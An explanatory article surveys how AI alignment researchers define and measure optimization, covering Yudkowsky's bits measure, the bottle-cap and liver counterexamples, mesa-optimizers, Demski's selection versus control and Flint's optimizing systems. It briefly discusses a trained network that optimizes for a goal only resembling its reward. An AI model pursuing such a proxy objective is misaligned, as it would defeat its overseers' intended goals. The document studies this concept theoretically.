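# What "optimization" means in AI alignment: selection, control and optimizing systems

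## Measuring optimization, and why a bottle cap is a problem

In writing about AI risk, an optimizer is roughly anything that steers the world or some part of it towards outcomes that rank high by some standard. Chess programs and human planners are common examples, and many people would add natural selection. The term matters because the systems that worry researchers most are strong optimizers with the wrong target. But the field has no accepted formal definition of optimization, according to *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail Research, and people mostly feel that they know it when they see it.

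A useful or well-designed thing isn't necessarily an optimizer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, discussed a Toyota Corolla in *Optimization* (2008). Almost all arrangements of the same atoms wouldn't drive, so the designers had to find one of the tiny fraction that would. The Corolla is highly optimized in that sense, but this doesn't imply that it optimizes anything itself.

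Machine learning makes the distinction harder to draw, since nobody designs the finished system piece by piece. Engineers start with an objective function, a rule that scores each option in a set called the search space. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, and the search space in training is every possible setting of those weights. The usual training method, gradient descent, works out which small change to each weight would improve the score, makes all the changes at once, and repeats. Almost everyone would call gradient descent an optimizer, but whether the network it produces is also one depends on the definition.

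### Optimization in bits

Yudkowsky's proposal, set out in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), was to ask how small a target a process has hit. Rank the possible outcomes from worse to better. Take the outcome that actually happened, and ask how probable it was, with no optimization going on, to get that outcome or a better one. Optimization power is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability:

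optimization power = −log₂ (default probability of doing at least as well)

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, give a small example. Suppose there are eight outcomes, all equally likely by default, and someone gets the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the default probability of doing at least that well is 1/4, and the optimization power is 2 bits. Getting the best outcome would be 3 bits, and getting the worst would be 0. Twenty bits corresponds to a default probability of about one in a million.

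The calculation depends on a preference ordering and a baseline, which is the probability assumed for each outcome when nothing is optimizing. If the person in the example had the opposite preferences, the same outcome would be second worst and would count as about 0.19 bits of optimization. If the baseline instead gave the top two outcomes a combined probability of one half, reaching the second best would count as 1 bit.

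Neither input is easy to supply. If you flip a coin thirty times, you get some string of heads and tails, and it is hard to show that no mind wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky's answer was that we should attribute a goal to a system only if describing what it wants, and how powerful it is, shortens the total description of what it does, and if no better description avoids goals altogether. For a coin that always lands heads, "the coin always comes up heads" is enough, and adding that the coin wants to land heads doesn't improve the description. Yudkowsky accepted that this test depends partly on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as moving parts and never need to mention goals.

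The baseline has drawn more complaints. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the number of bits differs enormously. The commenter also noted that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and thought that finding the right default distribution was basically the whole problem. The measure also doesn't account for the resources used. Exhaustive search, which tries every option, scores as well as any method can, so Yudkowsky reserved "intelligence" for optimization power relative to the resources used.

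A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay also spotted a statistical problem with his claim that a highly optimized event is strong evidence for an optimizer. Suppose that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. Then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

### The bottle cap and the liver

In August 2018 the AI researcher Daniel Filan criticized a family of definitions of optimization. He was concerned that someone might train a network by reward without knowing that the network had itself begun to optimize for something that only resembles the reward. He wanted a definition that would let people detect this by inspecting the algorithm before anyone ran it. Many definitions, including Yudkowsky's by Filan's account, instead say roughly that a system optimizes a goal to the extent that the goal is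 achieved much better than it would be if the system were absent or did something random.

Now screw a lid onto a bottle of water. Without the lid the water would evaporate or spill, and with it the water stays put. By the test, the lid is optimizing for water in the bottle. Filan thought this plainly wrong, because the lid is a rigid object that some real optimizer designed. (He credited the example to Abram Demski, another researcher.)

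Filan didn't consider the bottle cap his best case. Yudkowsky can reply that "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of a lid than any account of its goals. Filan disliked this reply because he thought a system can be an optimizer even when its every mistake can be predicted from its source code, but he still looked for an example the reply wouldn't cover.

Filan chose his own liver as an example. A liver is too complicated for a short mechanical summary. Without it, its owner would die, earn nothing and have a much smaller bank balance. With the rest of the body held fixed, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do to raise the balance much further. The liver therefore does well on the test for being an optimizer of a bank balance. Filan still thought it better to say that livers detoxify metabolites, synthesize proteins and make chemicals for digestion. Evolution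 explains the link with money, because it produced both the liver and the person who earns.

A reader suggested changing the test to pick out things that lie downstream of an optimizer. This would trace the lid to its designer and the liver to evolution. But it could also wrongly imply that the earth's crust lies downstream of something that was maximizing the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be no Holiday Inns without the crust. Alex Flint later dealt with the lid and the liver differently, by judging the whole physical system rather than the part.

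The lid and the liver pass the test when they shouldn't. Filan later described an optimizer that fails it, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The case is modeled on a thought experiment about moral responsibility, in which Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot if she had decided otherwise. Most people still hold her responsible, although she could not have done anything else. In Filan's version, a fairly good Go player imagines the consequences of various moves and picks the ones that make winning more likely. Unknown to the player, the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind, ready to take over if the player blunders or vanishes. Removing the player would therefore raise that side's chances of winning, so by the test the player isn't optimizing to win and might even be optimizing to lose.

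One reply to Filan disputes this. If the player wanted that side to win by any means, then failing to hand over to Shin is a shortcoming, and if the player wanted to win unaided, the test used the wrong goal. The reply works for a player who knows about Shin. For one who doesn't, its author conceded, we have to judge the moves by the player's own beliefs, which someone must then work out. The example also shows how much the measurement depends on Yudkowsky's baseline. If Shin would win 99 games in 100, the victory is worth about 0.01 bits against a baseline of "the world without this player", but a great many bits against a baseline of random moves.

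### Building a measure from utilities

In 2023, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel tried to fix a different weakness: a preference ordering ranks outcomes but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. Achieving the second-best of three outcomes should count for more if it is nearly as good as the best. A utility function is an objective function that includes this information. The sizes of the gaps between its values matter, as they must when an agent chooses between gambles. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a sensible measure of optimization shouldn't depend on them.

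The first idea was to measure every utility upwards from the worst outcome, then calculate what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The result stays the same if the units change, but it depends on the worst outcome considered, even if that outcome is impossible. Adding a bad enough impossible catastrophe leaves the differences between the real outcomes with almost no effect on the result, which defeats the purpose of using utilities.

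In a second post, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's *Optimisation Measures* (2023), they wrote down what they wanted. The measure takes a default distribution over outcomes, the distribution that an action brings about, and a utility function. It should satisfy six conditions:

- Continuity: small changes in the inputs never make the measure jump.
- Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
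- Invariance under translation: adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
- Zero for unchanged expected utility: an action that leaves expected utility where it was counts as no optimization.
- Strict monotonicity: of two actions, the one with the higher expected utility scores higher.
- Convex-linearity: a random mixture of two actions scores the weighted average of their scores.

Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over the outcomes an action might produce, violates three of these conditions: strict monotonicity, continuity and the zero condition. Strict monotonicity fails, for example, when three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely by default. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has expected utility 3 and scores about 0.58 bits. A gamble with even odds of the best and worst outcomes has a lower expected utility of 2 but scores about 0.79 bits.

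Some measures satisfy all six conditions, but they are just expected utility, shifted and rescaled. Convex-linearity makes the measure an average of scores for individual outcomes. Strict monotonicity makes those scores rank gambles exactly as the utility function does, so by a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, they must be the same utility function, shifted and rescaled. The zero condition fixes the shift. A typical example is the gain in expected utility over the default, divided by the difference in utility between two fixed reference outcomes. This is a reasonable quantity, but it hardly needs a new name. The unit could still depend on the inputs in a more complicated way, so the authors treated the result as moderately strong but not conclusive evidence against the project.

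Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested giving up convex-linearity. He starts with disturbance, a measure of how far an action shifts the probabilities, regardless of anyone's goals. He then defines the optimization in an action as the smallest disturbance that would have done at least as well. His post measures disturbance with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

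Suppose there are two outcomes, good and bad, each with a default probability of 1/2, and an action raises the chance of the good one to 3/4. The nearest distribution that does at least as well is the one the action produced, and its divergence from the default is

½ log₂(½ ÷ ¾) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) ≈ 0.21 bits.

At a chance of 9/10, the measure gives about 0.74 bits. At certainty it is infinite, where Yudkowsky's measure would give 1 bit. If the action had also shifted probability between two equally bad outcomes, that shift would change the world but add nothing to the score. The drawback of the proposal is that a random mix of actions can score less than the average of their separate scores. If a fair coin decides between doing nothing and taking the 9/10 action, the chance of the good outcome is 7/10, which scores about 0.13 bits, while the average of the two scores is 0.37 bits.

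It isn't clear that the other five conditions should be kept. A commenter on the post pointed out that a menial job might pay more than robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. Why should the robbery take less optimization? A reply suggested that only useful optimization should count. That depends on whether we want to measure how difficult a result is or how desirable it is, which the mathematics doesn't determine.

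These measures all take the goal and the default as given, so they don't help with the bottle cap. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returns to prediction. It measures how much better than random guessing one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it is optimizing a given utility function, well or badly. A mouse that runs towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always runs towards it, or always away from it, scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions. The maximum grows with the number of available actions and is zero for a thing with only one, which seems to rule out the bottle cap. The liver seems harder to rule out, because it could behave in many ways, and "it does whatever keeps the bank balance up" would probably predict its behaviour better than chance.

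Newer formal work still starts from the same two inputs. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) define an optimizer as a map that takes a level of power, a target function and a starting distribution, and returns a new distribution. At zero power, the distribution stays the same. As power grows, the expected value of the target never falls, and in the limit all the probability gathers near the best attainable values. This definition is useful for proving what strong optimization would do to the world, but it gives no procedure for deciding whether a liver or a neural network is an optimizer.

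### Looking inside

Filan had suggested that a better definition would refer to a system's internal workings. He noted that gradient ascent is recognizable as optimization because we can see that each step improves the objective a little. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the best-known definition of this kind a year later, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements "that score high according to some objective function", and if that function is "explicitly represented within the system". The search space may consist of outputs, policies, plans or strategies.

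On this search definition, behaviour alone never settles whether something is an optimizer. The bottle cap isn't one because it runs no optimization algorithm; the optimizer was the human who searched through possible designs for one that would hold water. The liver isn't one either, because it doesn't lay out options and rank them by their effect on anyone's savings. The Go player is an optimizer whether or not Shin Jinseo is present, and so are gradient descent and planning algorithms. An ordinary image classifier generally isn't, even if training optimized it heavily.

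A network could still qualify, for example by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the one that scores best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the training procedure that produced it the base optimizer. They use "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because the network's optimization is one level below the training process rather than one level above. The term refers to the whole trained network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

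Evan Hubinger explained why he defines an optimizer by its internals on AXRP, a podcast that Filan hosts. He argued that two networks can behave identically throughout training and then very differently in new situations, because one searches for ways to meet an objective and the other follows rules of thumb it has learned. To estimate which of them training will produce, researchers have to know what an optimizer looks like internally and how simple it is. Filan objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour, while researchers knew little about the insides of networks, so behaviour might be easier to predict. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour, but said that researchers can't tell the two networks apart by how they behave in training.

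The definition clearly excludes bottle caps, but it is much harder to apply to large neural networks, where nobody has labelled the search or the objective. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that this, together with how little researchers could see inside networks, would make it hard to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer. They also assumed that search is enough to give a system coherent objectives, though they granted that it might be neither necessary nor sufficient. Demski objected in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that the definition excludes the plant as well as the bottle cap.

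## Selection and control: Demski's two kinds of optimization

Demski posted *Selection vs Control* in June 2019 in response to the search definition. He thought people were using "optimizer" for two clusters of things, and that Hubinger and colleagues had included only the one he called selection. He wanted to include control as well. He had not formalized the difference, so he began with a typical example of each.

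### Annealing and the missile

His example of selection is simulated annealing, an optimization algorithm. Suppose we use it to find good weights for a small neural network. It builds a complete set of weights, scores it, makes a small random change and scores the result. It moves to the new set if that set is better. If the new set is worse by an amount d, it still moves there with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. For d = 1, that probability is about 37% when T is 1, and about 1 in 22,000 when T is 0.1. So the algorithm often accepts worse sets at first, but later accepts almost nothing but improvements. At the end it outputs one set of weights, and it doesn't matter how bad the discarded ones were.

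His example of control is a heat-seeking missile. Its sensors detect heat, the guidance system moves the fins in response, the missile turns a little, and the sensors take new readings. This repeats until the missile hits or misses. It can't fly to a hundred places and report which one contained the target. A later essay, *Control vs Selection*, imagines finding the target by selection instead, with a device that can teleport its user to any point in space and back.

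| | Selection | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Options it can try | Any in the search space, if there is time | One path; the others stay hypothetical |
| Feedback | A direct score for each option tried | Partial readings on the way, the full result only at the end |
| Effect of earlier choices | None on how good the other options are | They change which later choices are available, and how good those are |
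| What counts | Only the final output | Every step |

The most basic selection process is a filter, which accepts some things and rejects others. A filter is applied only once, so it can't optimize much. Natural selection is far more powerful because it repeats the filtering over many generations.

Demski's distinction affects Yudkowsky's measure, which depends on how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Suppose a program has a list of 1,024 valve settings, tests each one in simulation and outputs the best. A random pick would do as well once in 1,024 tries, so the program scores 10 bits. Anyone with the list and the objective function can check this score.

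Now suppose a float in a water tank moves the same valve to the same setting, but this time there is no list. If we assume the valve would otherwise be equally likely to stop at any setting, the float also scores 10 bits. If we assume a loose valve would end up at that setting half the time anyway, the float scores 1 bit. We could remove the float and watch, but "no float" is only one idea of what "no optimization" means, as the example of the Go player with Shin Jinseo standing behind them showed. The objective is also uncertain because the float need not represent a goal. We have to infer one, or calculate a score for each of several goals without any of them being the correct one.

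### From the bottle cap to the chess program

Demski then asked at what point a powerful controller becomes an agent, and went through five cases.

A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators (parts that act on the world). It may do its job very well, but in a very predictable way. Years later, a commenter argued that even a bottle cap is a simple controller, since it pushes back in proportion to the pressure inside the bottle until it breaks.

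A thermostat has a sensor, an actuator and a policy of correcting the temperature when the reading is too high or too low. Actual thermostats store the target temperature, but a similar system could have many sensors and actuators connected in such a complex way that no single part represents the target.

Demski described plants as very complex thermostats that achieve complicated goals in complicated environments without any apparent representation of a target.

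A guided missile can use a simple model of the world to track its target. It probably calculates its course from a formula without comparing alternatives, though Demski wasn't sure whether actual missiles work this way. If they do, a missile isn't an optimizer under the search definition, even though it has a model and an objective represented in that model.

A chess program has to play each game well, and every move matters, so it is a controller. It also considers many moves and evaluates each one, so it is the only one of the five that meets the search definition. Demski thought that things become "agent-like" somewhere before this point. He didn't construct a measure of "control power", but he suggested that someone might invent one that would be very low for bottle caps and high for things with complicated feedback loops, whether or not they search.

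In the comments, one of Hubinger's co-authors gave a reason for drawing the line at search. Given a very unfamiliar input, a selector will still choose something that scores well on its objective, while a controller seems more likely to just stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this argument, since a system might behave coherently in a very wide range of situations without any selection. They added that a purely behavioural definition would be useful, because behaviour does the damage, but the group hadn't been able to come up with one.

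### Search inside control, and control inside search

The chess program is a controller with a selector inside it, which Demski considered the best way known to build a powerful controller. Such a system usually has a model of its environment and searches the model for good actions. It can do well as a selector and badly as a controller, or the reverse. For example, a route planner with an old map might find the shortest route to the hospital, across a bridge that has since closed. It did perfectly as a selector, because no route on the map was shorter, but failed as a controller because the bridge was closed. Demski compared confusing selection with control to confusing a map with the territory it represents.

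Search also produces controllers. Engineers may train a neural network to steer a robot, using a physics simulation to generate many training examples easily. Evolution does something similar in the real world, selecting genes by whether their carriers survive.

Control can also occur inside a search. Each evaluation takes computing time that can't be recovered, so a clever search algorithm has to choose well which option to evaluate next. The algorithm is steering along a single path to find a good option quickly. Some algorithms even build a model of how scores vary across the search space. When each evaluation takes a very long time, it may be worth searching that model for the most informative next evaluation, which puts a selector inside a controller inside a selector. Demski added in the comments that this much planning usually takes more time than it saves.

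### Three attempts at a criterion

With so much nesting, a list of typical features can't classify every system. Demski tried using different features as the sole criterion, and found counterexamples to each.

Demski first considered the quality of feedback, which doesn't fully separate selection from control. If scoring an option takes no effort, a system can score them all and output the best. The harder scoring gets, the more the system has to rely on choosing well before it tests anything. If scoring is impossible, it must commit to one option without testing any, which is pure control. But stochastic gradient descent estimates each improvement from a small sample of data, and Demski still counted it as selection. Chess programs can't score a move exactly either, and rely on deeper searches and rough evaluations. A thermostat is still a controller even if its thermometer is perfect.

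A reader who works on control systems thought this account made control sound like a fallback for when search is impractical. The reader gave the example of a hot tub at 60°F that should be at 102°F. Many heating schedules are possible, but none works better than leaving the heater on while the water is too cold and off when it is too hot, so there is nothing to search for. The reader argued that people search when they haven't worked out how to calculate the answer. Demski agreed with most of this but disagreed that search is for the unknown and control for the known, because search works extremely well in chess, where the rules are exact and nothing is hidden.

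Demski's next candidate criterion was whether earlier choices affect later ones. The counterexample is the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. Those averages stay the same, so earlier pulls don't affect later payouts, and by this criterion the gambler is doing selection. Demski considered it control, because the gambler wins or loses money on every pull and has to keep deciding whether to try an uncertain machine or stay with the best one so far.

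This led him to the difference between offline algorithms, where only the end result matters, and online algorithms, where each result matters as it arrives. Gradient descent can therefore run offline for a million steps without producing anything useful. Few people would run it on a live website, because it can make a network much worse for a while before making it better. The criterion classifies the bandit correctly. Demski also thought it explained a common confusion about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Researchers originally intended reinforcement learning for online learning, but they now often use it offline to produce an agent that someone else will run.

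Demski thought this was the best criterion so far, but he saw natural selection as a counterexample. He considered it obviously selection, yet it looks much more like an online process. Some readers replied that it wasn't obviously selection, because its feedback is far from perfect, each generation has to start from the last, most possible genomes are out of reach, and there is no final output. If they are right, natural selection is not a counterexample, but it becomes a form of control, even though Demski had used it as an example of selection.

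### Two ways of looking at one system

Demski ended by suggesting that "selector" and "controller" may distinguish kinds of analysis rather than kinds of object. Calling something a selector describes its internal options, trials and scores, while calling it a controller describes how well it does in its surroundings, whatever the mechanism. But we can also look at a selector from outside, as researchers do when they ask how a trained network will perform on new data, and we can look inside a controller for parts that work as beliefs, goals and plans. A chess program needs both kinds of analysis, one for how it does against a human opponent and the other for how it searches through possible moves. Demski said that he was probably still somewhat confused about the issue, especially about how decision theory can apply to things in the world.

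A later post, *Selection vs Control as distinguishing different types of “space of possibilities”*, makes the same point about missiles. A missile is always a controller if the possibilities are real outcomes, because it flies only once, but it is a selector if it searches among possibilities represented inside it. The post favors naming the individual features over using either word, because a name for a cluster encourages people to assume that all its features occur together. For example, someone who hears that evolution is selection might assume that it has a final output.

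In a review of Demski's post, listed in *adamShimi's 2019 Reviews*, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi preferred to divide optimization into internal and external. Internal optimization is search, while external optimization is acting in a way that optimizes something, by any mechanism. Shimi based the external kind on Alex Flint's idea of an optimizing system, a physical system that tends towards a small set of states despite disturbances. Shimi thought that every internal optimizer is also an external one. A commenter disagreed, because a planner with a false picture of the world can search for good plans without optimizing anything in its environment. Shimi answered that the search still pushes the computer's own memory reliably towards certain states. This answer works only if we draw the system's boundary around the computer, and the planner with the false picture would then count as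 a success. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes a similar division between behavioural and mechanistic definitions of goal-directedness.

### Wentworth's pile of rocks

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, took up the comparison with maps in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021). Suppose you want to find the heaviest rock in a pile that doesn't exceed a reference weight. In search in the territory, you take each rock in turn and use a balance scale to compare it with the reference. You throw the rock away if it is heavier than the reference, and otherwise keep it if it is heavier than the best rock so far. In search in a map, you weigh everything first, type the numbers into a spreadsheet, run the same steps on the numbers, and then find the right rock. Both searches use the same algorithm, so you can't tell from the algorithm alone which kind of search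 it is.

A map takes effort to make, but you can make it before you know exactly what you will need it for, and then use it many times. Wentworth called it a capital investment. Commenters pointed out that even a balance scale can produce a useful map, because you can use it to sort the rocks. For 1,000 rocks, sorting takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, and after that each new reference weight takes about ten. Searching the unsorted pile takes 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons for each weight, so the map saves comparisons overall after about ten reference weights at most. But a map can be wrong. The scale may drift, someone may mistype a number, or you may pick up the wrong rock at the end, whereas searching the pile directly requires only that the balance works.

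Wentworth thought this was usually the right distinction behind selection and control, because alternatives that didn't happen exist only in a model. The distinction also changes where evolution belongs. Demski called evolution selection, but it works on real organisms and reaches only a tiny part of the space of possible DNA sequences, a space that people describe in a model.

Several commenters doubted that the line is sharp. A map is a physical object too, and a missile might use GPS to get near its target and then sensors to find it. One commenter, citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett, noted that you can move a thermostat to another room, or connect it to a water tank or a car, and it will control the temperature, water level or speed in the same way. The commenter thought the thermostat might therefore be searching a map, though one that leaves out almost everything. Wentworth closed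 by asking how to recognize a map, or a search running on one, inside a physical system, which anyone who wants to apply the search definition to a neural network has to answer.

### Goals without a score for everything

Richard Ngo used Demski's distinction in *On Goal-Models* (2026) to question whether utility functions describe intelligent agents' goals well. A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, so the usual examples depend on simple features that one can evaluate in almost any state, such as how much people consume. Ngo proposed thinking instead about goal-models, which are like world models but represent how someone wants the world to be. An architect may have a detailed idea of a great cathedral and how its parts fit together, and may know which changes would bring the building closer to it. But the architect might have no sensible way to score every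 other cathedral, or to choose between a 30% chance of one and a 40% chance of another.

Control resembles the way a rocket steers towards a target. The rocket keeps checking whether it is on course and correcting, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. Ngo suggested that a chief executive keeps a company on track in much the same way, while a high school student who wants to become a chief executive is too far from the goal to steer towards it and must first select a plan. Similarly, a dancer controls a performance but first has to choose a dance.

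Ngo suggested that control also operates above selection, rather than only carrying out the goals that selection sets. In this view, people see themselves as good, successful or loved, and they choose goals and plans that preserve that picture. Ngo called the idea fairly inchoate and admitted not knowing what a world-model is.

A commenter offered a working example of a system that pursues a goal without a utility function. A model trained to predict how Atari games go is given the condition that the player eventually wins, and it then predicts the player's next action. Playing the predicted actions works fairly well, although the model has no reward function and may not be able to estimate the chance of winning. It also doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to win.

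Another commenter thought that Ngo had misapplied the distinction. The commenter argued that choosing a career in advance is still control, because the student will have only one, and that the same is true of a dancer who picks a dance beforehand. The dancer's choice would be closer to selection if the dancer learned half a dozen dances, performed them all for a coach and kept the one the coach liked best. Demski's account of nesting allows for both readings, because the student compares many careers in imagination, which is selection, and then lives through one of them, which is control.

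## Optimizing systems: Flint's definition and the objections to it

To call something a selector or a controller, we first have to identify the part of the world that does the selecting or controlling. Alex Flint dropped that requirement in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He treats the builders of a house, their bricks and the site as one physical system and asks what state that system tends toward. If someone knocked down a wall at night, the builders would put it back the next day, and the system would still end up containing the house in the blueprint.

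The definition has four parts:

- The configuration space is the set of all states the system could be in.
- The target set is a small set of those states, towards which the system tends to move.
- The basin of attraction is the larger set of starting states from which it moves there.
- A perturbation is a disturbance while the system is running.

An optimizing system is one that tends to move from anywhere in its basin to the target set, and keeps heading there despite perturbations. If something pushes the system out of its basin, Flint says that the system dies, and he describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth leaving its own basin.

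Yudkowsky's measure depends on how improbable the final outcome was, while Flint's definition depends mainly on whether the system recovers from a disturbance. For the float in the water tank, we could change the water level and see whether the level returns, and we wouldn't have to decide what the valve would have done without a float.

Flint also proposed three scales for comparing optimizing systems. Robustness is how many kinds of perturbation a system can withstand, and how large they can be. A self-driving car can still reach its destination if someone moves it to another street, but probably not if someone scrambles its memory. Duality is how clearly we can separate the part that optimizes from the part being optimized, and it is high for a robot moving a vase. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target set while leaving it an optimizing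 system. Changing a few numbers in the robot's memory would make it move the vase somewhere else, but no such change would make a ball roll to a different place in a valley.

### The square root of two

Flint's first example is a short program that finds √2 by gradient descent. The objective function is (x² − 2)², which the program tries to make as small as possible. Its slope is 4x(x² − 2), and at each step the program subtracts 0.001 times the slope from its current estimate:

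new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2) = x(1.008 − 0.004x²)

The estimate starts at 1, goes to 1.004 and then to about 1.008, and after roughly 1,300 steps the slope is so close to zero that the program stops. If we overwrite the estimate with 5 halfway through, the next values are 4.54 and 4.20, and the estimate eventually falls back to √2. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote an important variable while they were running.

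Flint wrote that the final answer would be identical to the last bit if the program had time to converge fully. When a reader asked about the last digit, he conceded that most numerical algorithms aren't quite that stable. With the stopping rule in his code, runs that approach the answer from below and from above stop about a billionth apart.

He also wrote that the first guess "can be any number whatsoever". That is wrong, as a few starting values show:

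| First guess | Next two values | Where it ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −1.004, −1.008 | −√2 |
| 0 | none, since the slope is zero | 0 |
| 15 | 1.62, 1.616 | √2 |
| 20 | −11.84, −5.30 | −√2 |
| 22 | −20.42, 13.46 | √2 |
| 30 | −77.76, about 1,802 | Nowhere; the numbers keep growing |

Every guess between 0 and about 15.87 leads to √2. Above that, x² is more than 252, so the multiplier in the formula is negative and the estimate jumps to the other side of zero. It may then settle at either root. If the guess is above about 22.4, each jump lands farther from zero than the last. The same limits apply if the estimate is overwritten mid-run, so replacing it with 30 would make it diverge. A smaller step would widen the basin, but it would still be finite.

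The error doesn't undermine the definition, which leads us to expect a basin with an edge. The basin depends on the target set. If we count both roots as targets, the basin includes 20 and −1. The program is also retargetable. If we reverse the sign of the step size, it climbs the objective function and moves to 0 from any start between −√2 and √2.

### From the valley to the liver

A ball in a valley is a simple optimizing system. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if we push it on the way, but not if we turn it into a cube. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the ball can also get past a barrier across the slope, because the robot can lift it over. But the robot also makes the system fragile in new ways. Flipping the sign of one calculation might make the robot carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint concluded that optimization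 is a matter of degree.

A tree is also an optimizing system under Flint's definition. He imagined one in a sealed region 100 metres on each side, with soil and air. The target set contains all the ways the tree could be fully grown, and the basin includes a seed in the ground. Cutting off a branch changes which of those states the tree reaches, but it still grows. The tree has no separate part that does the optimizing. Natural selection explains where the tree came from, but it isn't driving this tree's growth. DNA is a better candidate for the optimizer, but it does nothing without the rest of the cell, and every cell has its own copy. To give the leaves a new shape, we would have to change all the copies at once, so Flint placed the tree between the ball and the robot in retargetability.

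Billiard balls rolling on a table aren't an optimizing system. They will stop, but if we move one of them before they do, they end up in a different arrangement.

The bottle cap fails to meet the definition for a similar reason. Water that starts inside the bottle stays inside, so the basin is no larger than the target set. If we take a molecule out, nothing brings it back.

Flint rejected Filan's question about the liver. A person trying to make money, together with the economy, is an optimizing system with a high bank balance as its target. The liver is necessary for this, but asking whether it is the part that optimizes is like asking whether the planet or the star is orbiting. Filan replied in the comments that a liver clearly is an optimizer, since it keeps the body's chemistry stable, but his question had been whether it optimizes its owner's income. Flint's definition can express this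 distinction if we draw the system's boundary around the liver and its blood supply. The chemistry tends to return to normal after a disturbance, but nothing inside the boundary moves towards a high bank balance.

Flint was inconsistent about whether a satellite in orbit is an optimizing system. He first said it isn't, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it doesn't return to the old one. Later he gave the same satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into, and he counted such a loop as a target set. The first answer is right for a satellite without thrusters, because nearby paths converge on a limit cycle but not on an ordinary orbit.

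### Who chooses the states?

Several readers objected that Flint's definition gives different results depending on how we describe the system. One gave the example of adding dummy variables to a program and resetting them to zero at every step. A hundred bits of these variables would make the basin 2¹⁰⁰ times larger and leave the target set the same size, so a trivial program would look like a very powerful optimizer. The reader thought we might require the simplest description, but that observers with different assumptions could still disagree about which description is simplest.

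Another reader imagined a bottle cap that lets water molecules in but not out, so that all the water in a sealed room would eventually end up in the bottle. If we describe this system as Flint described the ordinary bottle, with a basin that includes only water already inside, it isn't an optimizing system. The reader suggested choosing a target set first, then defining the basin as every state that actually leads to it. This correctly classifies the bottle with the one-way cap as an optimizing system and excludes the ordinary bottle.

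We still have to choose the target set. The same reader pointed out that a satellite in a low orbit is an optimizing system if the target is burnt debris on the ground, because air resistance slowly brings it down. If the satellite has thrusters that hold it in its orbit, it is an optimizing system whose target is that orbit, and air resistance is the perturbation.

A more serious version of the objection rests on entropy, which roughly counts the arrangements of atoms that fit a system's overall condition. Entropy tends to increase in a closed system, so a commenter concluded that no closed physical system can move into a smaller set of states. A sealed box of soil and spores may grow a mushroom, but it also warms up, and vastly more arrangements of atoms fit the warm box with a mushroom than fit the original box.

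Flint had considered a related problem, that every sealed system eventually runs out of usable energy, and suggested either assuming an outside power source or setting a time limit. The time limit doesn't help with the mushroom, which grows long before the energy in the box runs out. An outside power source may help, because a system that can get rid of heat can become more ordered, but Flint wanted the system to be closed. The ball in the valley avoids the problem only because we record its position and ignore the heat from friction. So the definition needs a rule for which features of a state count, and Flint didn't give one.

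The size of a perturbation raises the same difficulty. Flicking a switch is a tiny physical change, but it can turn an AI system off. One commenter argued that we can't usefully measure perturbations without already knowing which part of the system does the optimizing. The commenter preferred to define optimization by the computation a system carries out, which is closer to the search definition.

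Another objection, which Flint accepted, is that duality is a poor test of whether a system contains an AI. A well-built AI system might survive the loss of a server or some errors in its own code, and we would still call it the optimizer and the rest of the world the thing it optimizes.

### Solvers and speed

Some optimization doesn't start from a guess and gradually approach a target. A program could instead write down the slope of the objective function, set it equal to zero and solve the equation by algebra. In the √2 example, this gives 0, √2 and −√2 as the only candidates, and comparing their scores rules out 0. Most people would call the program an optimizer, even though it would get the wrong answer if someone changed a line of its calculation.

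Flint called this a fascinating case. The commenter who raised it noted that such solvers often use iterative methods for part of the work. To write √2 as a decimal, for example, the program would still need a way to calculate square roots, and this inner calculation could be an optimizing system. Its target would be a correct square root, though, not the solution to the whole problem. The commenter thought much reasoning works this way, so making the inner optimizers safe might not make the whole AI system safe.

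The target set is hard to define when a goal has no end point. A commenter gave the example of someone who wants to travel as fast as possible. Whatever speed they reach, they will try to go faster, so they have no set of states to arrive at. Flint had met the same problem with the bank balance, which has no upper limit.

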